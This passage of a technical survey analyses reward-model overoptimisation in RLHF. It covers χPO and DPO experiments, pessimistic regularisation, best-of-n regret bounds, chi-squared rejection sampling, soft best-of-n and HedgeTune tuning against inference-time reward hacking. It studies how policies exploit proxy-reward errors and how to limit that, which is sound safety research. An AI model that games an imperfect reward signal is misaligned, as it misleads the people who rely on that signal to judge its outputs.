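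Zhao and colleagues checked their results in small simulations and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the simulations, the reference policy's coverage affected the results under KL but barely changed them under chi-squared. On MNIST, the difference under KL also disappeared once there was enough data.

### Experiments with χPO

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judged whether each trained model's summaries beat a baseline. The table gives average win rates (%) with standard errors over three random seeds.

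| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The best results of χPO and DPO are about the same, but χPO tolerates long training and a small $\beta$, which severely degraded the DPO models. Even so, χPO's win rate fell by about eight points between the second and fourth passes at $\beta = 0.05$.

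At the same $\beta$, the χPO policy also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. Part of its advantage may therefore come from a stronger penalty that acts like early stopping. Only a comparison at equal KL divergence could rule this out.

Most of the χPO runs didn't use the link function from the theorem. The density ratio made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used $w^a+\gamma\log w$ and tried $a = \tfrac14$ or 1 and $\gamma = 0.1$ or 1. Their listed settings imply that $a$ was $\tfrac14$ in five of the six rows and 1 only for two passes at $\beta = 0.05$. With $a = \tfrac14$, the penalty corresponds to a divergence of order 1.25, which is closer to KL (order 1) than to chi-squared (order 2). They note that such penalties have similar guarantees but with a slower dependence on $n$. χPO was also tuned over up to four configurations at each setting, while DPO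 has no matching parameters.

The experiment therefore supports the general idea of a penalty stricter than KL, but it includes only one direct test of the mixed chi-squared penalty, in which χPO was ahead by 5.8 points.

### Other routes to pessimism

Zhihan Liu and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2024, which Huang and colleagues describe and criticise. Its starting point is to train the policy against the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons well. This max–min problem has a guarantee based on the coverage of the comparison policy, but it is hard to solve for a language model. Reversing the order, so that one finds the least favourable reward first and the best policy for it second, turns the problem into the DPO loss plus a supervised term,

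$$-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\log\pi(y)],$$

which trains the policy to keep reproducing the reference policy's responses. The weight $\alpha$ controls the amount of pessimism.

The two orders are equivalent if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The rewards a neural network can represent generally don't form a convex set. In the construction with two rare answers, the set contains only two rewards, and the supervised term has the same value for both resulting policies, so this term can't stop the learner from choosing the wrong one. If the set also contained the average of the two rewards, that average would give each rare answer a reward of 0.5 on the second prompt, the same as the standard answer. Under the least favourable reward, favouring a rare answer would then have no advantage.

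Up to a constant, the supervised term equals $\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, the reversed KL divergence, so it does little to stop a rare response from becoming common. This criticism concerns the term's theoretical guarantee. The term may still help in practice, since it directly counters DPO's tendency to lower the probability of good responses.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, penalise only text that is unlike the reward model's training data. Their reward model keeps its language-model output layer, which learns to predict the next token in the training responses. Call this distribution $b(a|s)$, where $s$ is the prompt and the text so far and $a$ is the next token. A token is supported if $b(a|s)>0$. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each token,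 which is the reward it expects to follow, by repeatedly applying

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } b(a|s)>0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding the token, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value, so unsupported tokens always look like the worst choice. Dai and colleagues prove that the updates converge and that a policy using only supported tokens gets the same values as it would without the rule. Chi-squared regularisation, by contrast, penalises every departure from the reference policy, even where the reward model is accurate.

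Dai and colleagues tested whether the proxy reward model is more accurate on supported responses. They collected responses throughout an RLHF run and paired each with one from the initial model. The proxy agreed with a gold reward model on 75.9% of pairs with only supported tokens, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported responses. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. They report that their method beat the baselines at preventing overoptimisation.

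The guarantee concerns the supported policy that scores highest on the proxy reward, so it doesn't limit errors on supported text, where the proxy still misranked about a quarter of pairs. A response made entirely of supported tokens can still be far too rare for the reward model to have learned about it. A language model's predicted probabilities are never exactly zero, so an engineer has to choose a threshold below which a token counts as unsupported.

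### When new comparisons are available

The case for chi-squared so far depends on the data being fixed. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study a learner that collects a new comparison in each of $T$ rounds. Their first algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, then refits the reward. The algorithm adds a bonus to uncertain rewards, which is the opposite of pessimism. Trying an overrated response is useful because the next comparison can show that its estimated reward was too high.

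The policy's total shortfall over $T$ rounds, measured on the penalised objective, provably grows at most in proportion to $\log T$. This holds for KL and for every other f-divergence the analysis covers, so the mixed chi-squared penalty doesn't improve the proven rate. Pure chi-squared falls outside the theory for the same reason that it doesn't work in DPO.

The choice of divergence affects only a constant, the largest value of $1/(wf''(w))$ over responses and possible rewards. For KL this is 1. Wu and colleagues use the mixed penalty $f(w) = w\log w+(w-1)^2$, which gives $1/(1+2w)$. This is always below 1, but it reaches 0.98 for a response whose density ratio is 0.01. A well-trained policy gives many poor responses a ratio at least that low, so the guaranteed improvement over KL may be tiny.

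The second algorithm oversamples the responses whose probabilities are most sensitive to errors in the reward, instead of calculating a bonus. Its final shortfall shrinks like $1/T$. The bound contains a similar constant, averaged over the policy's own responses. For the mixed penalty this average is at most one third, compared with 1 for KL. But near the reference policy, the mixed penalty is three times as strong as a KL penalty with the same coefficient, and tripling the KL coefficient would also reduce the KL bound by a factor of three.

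The same problem affects Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used 10 possible responses and a linear reward. The mixed penalty led to smaller shortfalls than the KL penalty, but they measured each penalty's shortfall on its own penalised objective. A stronger penalty keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference policy, which can make the shortfall smaller even if the true reward is no higher.

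Collecting new comparisons thus removes most of chi-squared's theoretical advantage, provided that the learner can represent the true reward. In practice it may not be able to, and Wolf and colleagues found that the benefits of repeated rounds of comparisons soon levelled off.

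## Best-of-n sampling with an imperfect reward model

χPO and similar methods make the policy cautious during training. An engineer who can't afford to retrain a model can instead be cautious when choosing among its responses. Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest way to choose, but it has no penalty coefficient that an engineer could raise if the reward model turns out to be unreliable.

### The number of draws as the only setting

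In best-of-$n$ sampling, the number of draws $n$ sets the divergence from the reference policy $\pi_0$ and caps the density ratio at $n$. The cap holds because a response $y$ can be selected only if it is drawn at least once, which happens with probability at most $n\pi_0(y)$. A rare response with the highest proxy reward has a density ratio close to $n$ because it is selected whenever it is drawn.

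Suppose the reference policy gives a faulty response, with true reward 0 and proxy reward 2, with probability 0.001. The other responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. Best-of-$n$ then picks the faulty response with probability $1-0.999^n$.

| n | Chance of picking the faulty response | Its density ratio | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
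|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 95 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 632 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The true reward peaks at $n = 31$. These probabilities would be the same if the faulty response had a proxy reward of 2,000, because best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores.

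### How far best-of-n can fall short

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how much true reward best-of-$n$ loses to an imperfect reward model. (Audrey Huang is the first author of both this paper and the χPO paper.) They fix one prompt and assume that both rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Let $s$ be the reward model's root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, so $s^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\varepsilon^2]$. For any comparison policy $\pi^*$ with coverage coefficient $C$, the shortfall in true reward, usually called regret, satisfies

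$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[r] \lesssim \frac{R\,C\log(R/s)}{n} + s\sqrt n,$$

provided that $n$ is at least a constant times $C\log(R/s)$.

The second term comes from the cap on the density ratio. The average density ratio under best-of-$n$ is at most $n$, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the average size of the error is at most $s\sqrt n$. In the example, $s = 0.063$, so the bound at $n = 100$ is 0.63. The actual average error is 0.19.

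The first term comes from comparing best-of-$n$ with a second selection rule, which accepts or rejects each of the same $n$ draws so as to imitate $\pi^*$. Best-of-$n$ always gets at least as much proxy reward as this rule because it picks the highest-scoring draw. The imitation fails only on responses whose density ratio under $\pi^*$ is too large for $n$ draws to reproduce. Under $\pi^*$, the probability of a density ratio above $M$ is at most $C/M$, and $n$ draws can reproduce ratios up to nearly $n$.

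Increasing $n$ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Ignoring logarithms, the best $n$ is proportional to $(RC/s)^{2/3}$, which gives a shortfall proportional to $(RCs^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection rule can guarantee a shortfall below $\tfrac14 s\sqrt C$, however many responses it draws. If the reward model's error fell by a factor of 100, this limit would fall by the same factor, but the guarantee for best-of-$n$ would improve only by a factor of about 22.

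A separate problem constructed for each $n$ shows that the $s\sqrt n$ term is real. For $n = 100$ and $s = 0.05$, one such problem has a good response with probability 0.25 and true reward 1, a flawed response with probability 0.005 and true reward 0.5, and a worthless response the rest of the time. The reward model scores the flawed response 1 and the good one 0.93. Best-of-100 picks the flawed response 39% of the time, so its true reward is on average 0.20 below that of the good response. In the same problem, the average shortfall is 0.50 for best-of-1,000 and only 0.05 for best-of-16.

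A second construction shows that tuning $n$ doesn't always help. For every $n$, there is a problem in which best-of-$n$ falls short by an amount proportional to $s^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, even though $C$ is small. In this construction, the comparison policy's density ratio is modest on average but has a very large maximum. If the maximum is also modest, tuned best-of-$n$ matches the general limit, except that the maximum replaces $C$ and there is an extra logarithmic factor. This is the case for questions with right and wrong answers. If the reference policy is right with probability $p$, a policy that gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, has a density ratio of $1/p$ on each of them, so the average and maximum ratios are equal.

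### Sampling from the chi-squared-regularised policy

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, has two settings. The number of draws $n$ controls only the amount of computation, and a coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the algorithm penalises divergence from $\pi_0$. The algorithm aims to sample from the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)$, whose density ratio to $\pi_0$ is $w(y) = \max(\hat r(y)-\nu,0)/\beta$ for some cutoff $\nu$.

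1. Draw $n$ responses from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the cutoff $\nu$ at which $w$ averages 1 over these responses. The first guess is the average score minus $\beta$. If some scores are below the guess, drop the lowest and recalculate, until every remaining score is above the cutoff.
3. Calculate $M = (R-\nu)/\beta$, the largest density ratio that any response could have.
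4. Draw a new set of responses and go through them one at a time, accepting each with probability $w(y)/M$. Return the first one accepted.
5. If the algorithm accepts none of the $n$ responses, return one more draw from the reference policy.

In the example with one faulty response in a thousand, setting $R = 2$ and $\beta = 0.03$ gives an exact cutoff of 0.76 and $M = 41$. The algorithm always accepts the faulty response when it comes up. It has an 11% chance of accepting a response with a reward of 0.9 and never accepts one below 0.76. It takes 41 draws on average to accept a response, which has a 4.1% chance of being the faulty one. The average true reward is 0.88. Allowing a million draws would not change these results, because the algorithm stops at the first acceptance instead of searching for the highest score.

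Best-of-31 does better here, with 0.94. The chi-squared policy uses the size of the faulty score as well as its rank, and this score is far above all the others.

The earlier bound for a chi-squared penalty also holds for the shortfall here, up to a constant and with $s$ as the error, for any $\beta$ and any $n$ larger than about $R/\beta$ times a logarithm. Setting $\beta = s/\sqrt C$ makes the bound proportional to $s\sqrt C$, which matches the limit for any selection rule. The bound doesn't get worse as $n$ grows, a property that Huang and colleagues call scaling-monotonicity. The true reward may still fall as $n$ increases if it starts above the level that the bound guarantees.

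The better guarantee requires more draws. For $s = 0.01$, $C = 4$ and $R = 1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-$n$ needs about 54 draws for a shortfall of 0.07, while the chi-squared method needs about 200 for a shortfall of 0.02. No algorithm can do much better, since any method that uses $n$ draws, with $n$ below about $1/s$, has a shortfall of at least roughly $1/n$ on some problem.

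Rejection sampling needs about as many draws as the policy's largest density ratio. This is practical here because the largest ratio grows only in proportion to $1/\beta$, as with χPO, whereas under a KL penalty it can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$.

### Experiments on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses per question with five language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four reward models scored the responses, ranging in size from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ARMO-RM (built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model). The true reward is whether the final answer is correct. The table gives some of the percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base model, with standard errors.

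| Base model | Task | Reward model | Chi-squared method | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | GSM8K | OASST | +0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | OASST | +4.2 ± 1.8 | −12.1 ± 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | OASST | +10.3 ± 6.5 | −20.1 ± 8.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | MATH | ARMO-RM | +26.7 ± 4.0 | +21.7 ± 4.2 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +53.2 ± 1.8 | +63.7 ± 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | ARMO-RM | +91.4 ± 9.4 | +102.1 ± 10.3 |

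With OASST, the weakest reward model, the chi-squared method was ahead in ten of eleven comparisons and tied in the other. With the other three reward models, it was ahead in only 18 of 33. The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because $\beta$ is tuned for each case while $n$ is fixed at 8,192. When Huang and colleagues tuned $n$ as well, the two methods performed about the same. They attribute this to the tasks, since theory predicts that tuned best-of-$n$ is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

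A large $n$ is sometimes the right choice. On one GSM8K question, ARMO-RM scored at least one correct answer above every incorrect one, so best-of-$n$ would always be right with enough draws, and limiting $n$ would only reduce accuracy.

They also tried AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, but with 128 prompts and five repetitions the results were too noisy to tell the methods apart. The setting where theory predicts the largest advantage for the chi-squared method therefore remains almost untested.

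### Average reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average true reward is the wrong measure for open-ended tasks because people only ever compare responses. They instead measure the win rate, which is the probability that a selected response beats one from the reference policy, and they measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two responses from that policy. By these measures, tuned best-of-$n$ is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than the alternative they propose.

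The difference arises partly because the chi-squared method depends on the scale of the scores. If the faulty response in the example had a proxy reward of 2,000 instead of 2, best-of-31 would still earn 0.94, but the chi-squared policy with $\beta = 0.03$ would always return the faulty response. Setting $\beta$ to 32, the formula's value for the larger error, would prevent this, but the policy would then earn 0.47, slightly less than the reference policy.

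Best-of-$n$ still overoptimises when $n$ is too large, whichever measure one uses. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that penalises a policy only for probability in excess of $M$ times that under $\pi_0$. The penalty is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\max(w-M,0)]$, where $w$ is the density ratio. They prove that, with suitable tuning, the variant is optimal for win rate and doesn't get worse as $n$ grows.

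However, a win rate does not measure how bad the losses are. Best-of-31 wins about 94% of comparisons in the example. If the faulty response had a true reward of −100, the win rate would stay the same, but the average true reward would fall from 0.94 to −2.1. Average true reward is the more relevant measure when failures are rare but serious.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-$n$ also draws $n$ responses, but it picks one at random, giving response $i$ the probability

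$$\frac{\exp(\hat r(y_i)/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^n \exp(\hat r(y_j)/\beta)}.$$

As the temperature $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-$n$. As $\beta$ grows, it becomes a random draw from the reference policy. If $n$ grows while $\beta$ stays fixed, it approaches the exponential tilt $\pi_\beta$, the optimal KL-penalised policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence from $\pi_\beta$ to the soft best-of-$n$ policy is at most

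$$\log\Big(1+\frac{\chi^2(\pi_\beta\|\pi_0)}{n}\Big).$$

The paper writes the numerator as the squared coefficient of variation of $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, which equals the chi-squared divergence. The number of draws must therefore be large compared with the chi-squared divergence of the target policy. For a normally distributed reward and a tilt of 5 nats, that divergence is about 22,000. The paper also shows that the $1/n$ rate can't be improved in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, its bound guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.01 from the tilt if $\beta\ge 0.27$ with 1,000 draws, or $\beta\ge 0.12$ with 100,000.

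Being close to the KL-optimal policy for the proxy doesn't guarantee a high true reward. In the example with one faulty response, exponential tilting reaches a true reward of at most 0.68, at $\beta\approx 0.33$. A soft best-of-$n$ policy with a moderate $n$ can reach a much higher true reward, because the limited number of draws also constrains the policy.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the KL divergence of soft best-of-$n$ from the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and $R$ it is at most

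$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\exp(-R/\beta)}.$$

This bound never exceeds $R/\beta$, so the temperature limits the divergence even with unlimited draws. With $R = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, it is 1.99 nats, and it approaches 2 as $n$ grows.

They also bound the shortfall from the best possible policy. Let $C_r$ and $C_{\hat r}$ be one divided by the reference probability of the responses with the highest true and proxy reward, respectively. The bound is

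$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\big(\sqrt{C_{\hat r}}+\sqrt{C_r}\big) + 2R\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{C_{\hat r}-1}{n}\Big)} + \beta\log C_r, \qquad \varepsilon_\beta = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp(\varepsilon^2/\beta)\big].$$

The error measure $\varepsilon_\beta$ is close to the mean squared error when the temperature $\beta$ is high and rises to the square of the largest error as $\beta$ approaches zero. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the last term but gives rare errors more weight. For ordinary best-of-$n$, the last term disappears and the bound uses the largest error on any response. This bound stays finite as $n$ grows, unlike the $s\sqrt n$ bound. But if the highest-scoring response has a probability of one in a thousand, the first term multiplies the error by at least 32, so the bound is informative only for very accurate reward models.

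Aminian and colleagues give conditions under which the upper bound for soft best-of-$n$ is lower than the one for best-of-$n$. A lower upper bound doesn't prove that soft best-of-$n$ performs better, so the evidence for this has to come from experiments. They sampled from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and used another language model's judgements as the true reward. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large $n$, and a moderate temperature reduced the fall.

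### Tuning n or the temperature with gold labels

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* treats the decline in true reward as a problem of finding the right setting. It defines the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, locates this threshold from a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores.

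HedgeTune first replaces each proxy score with its rank $u$ between 0 and 1. Let $r(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at rank $u$. Best-of-$n$ then has an average true reward of $\int_0^1 r(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du$, and setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds $n$ to a whole number. For soft best-of-$n$, it keeps $n$ fixed and adjusts the temperature. When $n$ is large, the best temperature is the one at which the selected responses' rank by reward-model score is uncorrelated with their true reward.

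The method relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as $n$ changes. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses ranked between the top 10% and the top 1% and for those in the top 0.01%, and 0 for the rest. Best-of-$n$ then has an average true reward of 0.09 at $n = 1$, 0.71 at 25, 0.06 at 500 and 1.00 at 100,000. The conclusion holds for best-of-$n$ if $r(u)$ itself rises and then falls. Curves for single prompts can be irregular, as in the riddle that Gao and colleagues described. It is therefore safer to calculate the average true reward for every $n$ from the labelled sample than to stop at the first solution.

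The gold labels need to be collected only once, and they can come from a larger reward model or a language model acting as judge. Which responses are labelled matters more than how many. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 responses would miss the faulty one 37% of the time, and the calibration would then place no limit on $n$. If an engineer instead drew 10,000 responses and labelled at least the 100 with the highest proxy scores, the labelled set would almost certainly include the faulty response.

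One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The proxy and true rewards agreed except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When they disagreed on only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-$n$ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-$n$ from about 50 draws onwards. A second experiment used 44-million-parameter proxies, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning recovered the peak gold reward in cases where that reward rose and then fell, but the best setting was the reference policy when the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout.

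### Samples, knowledge and sensitivity

The example with one faulty response allows a direct comparison of how many draws each method needs. The table shows each method at its tuned setting and at settings ten times too cautious and ten times too aggressive. For the chi-squared method, the figure is the average number of draws until the first acceptance, assuming the cutoff is already known.

| Method | Setting | Draws per prompt | Average true reward |
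|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, too cautious | $n = 3$ | 3 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-n, tuned | $n = 31$ | 31 | 0.94 |
| Best-of-n, too aggressive | $n = 310$ | 310 | 0.73 |
| Chi-squared, too cautious | $\beta = 0.3$ | 6 | 0.74 |
| Chi-squared, tuned | $\beta = 0.03$ | 41 | 0.88 |
| Chi-squared, too aggressive | $\beta = 0.003$ | 354 | 0.63 |

The chi-squared method is about as sensitive to $\beta$ as best-of-$n$ is to $n$. Its advantage is that extra draws do no harm once $\beta$ is right, whereas each extra draw in best-of-$n$ increases optimisation against the reward model. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a range of $\beta$ values reduced overoptimisation, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning $\beta$.

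The theoretically best $\beta$ and the best $n$ both depend on the error $s$ and the coverage coefficient. Estimating $s$ requires true rewards for some responses, so in practice either method needs roughly the same gold labels as HedgeTune. Finding the cutoff also requires sampling responses, although the experiments reused the same responses for both steps. Soft best-of-$n$ has two settings to tune and no cutoff to estimate.

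Very large samples add little benefit even with a perfect reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that, for normally distributed rewards, no selection rule can average more than $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 draws averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages 3.9. If the reward model may be wrong about one response in a thousand, the extra 1.4 standard deviations are rarely worth the risk.
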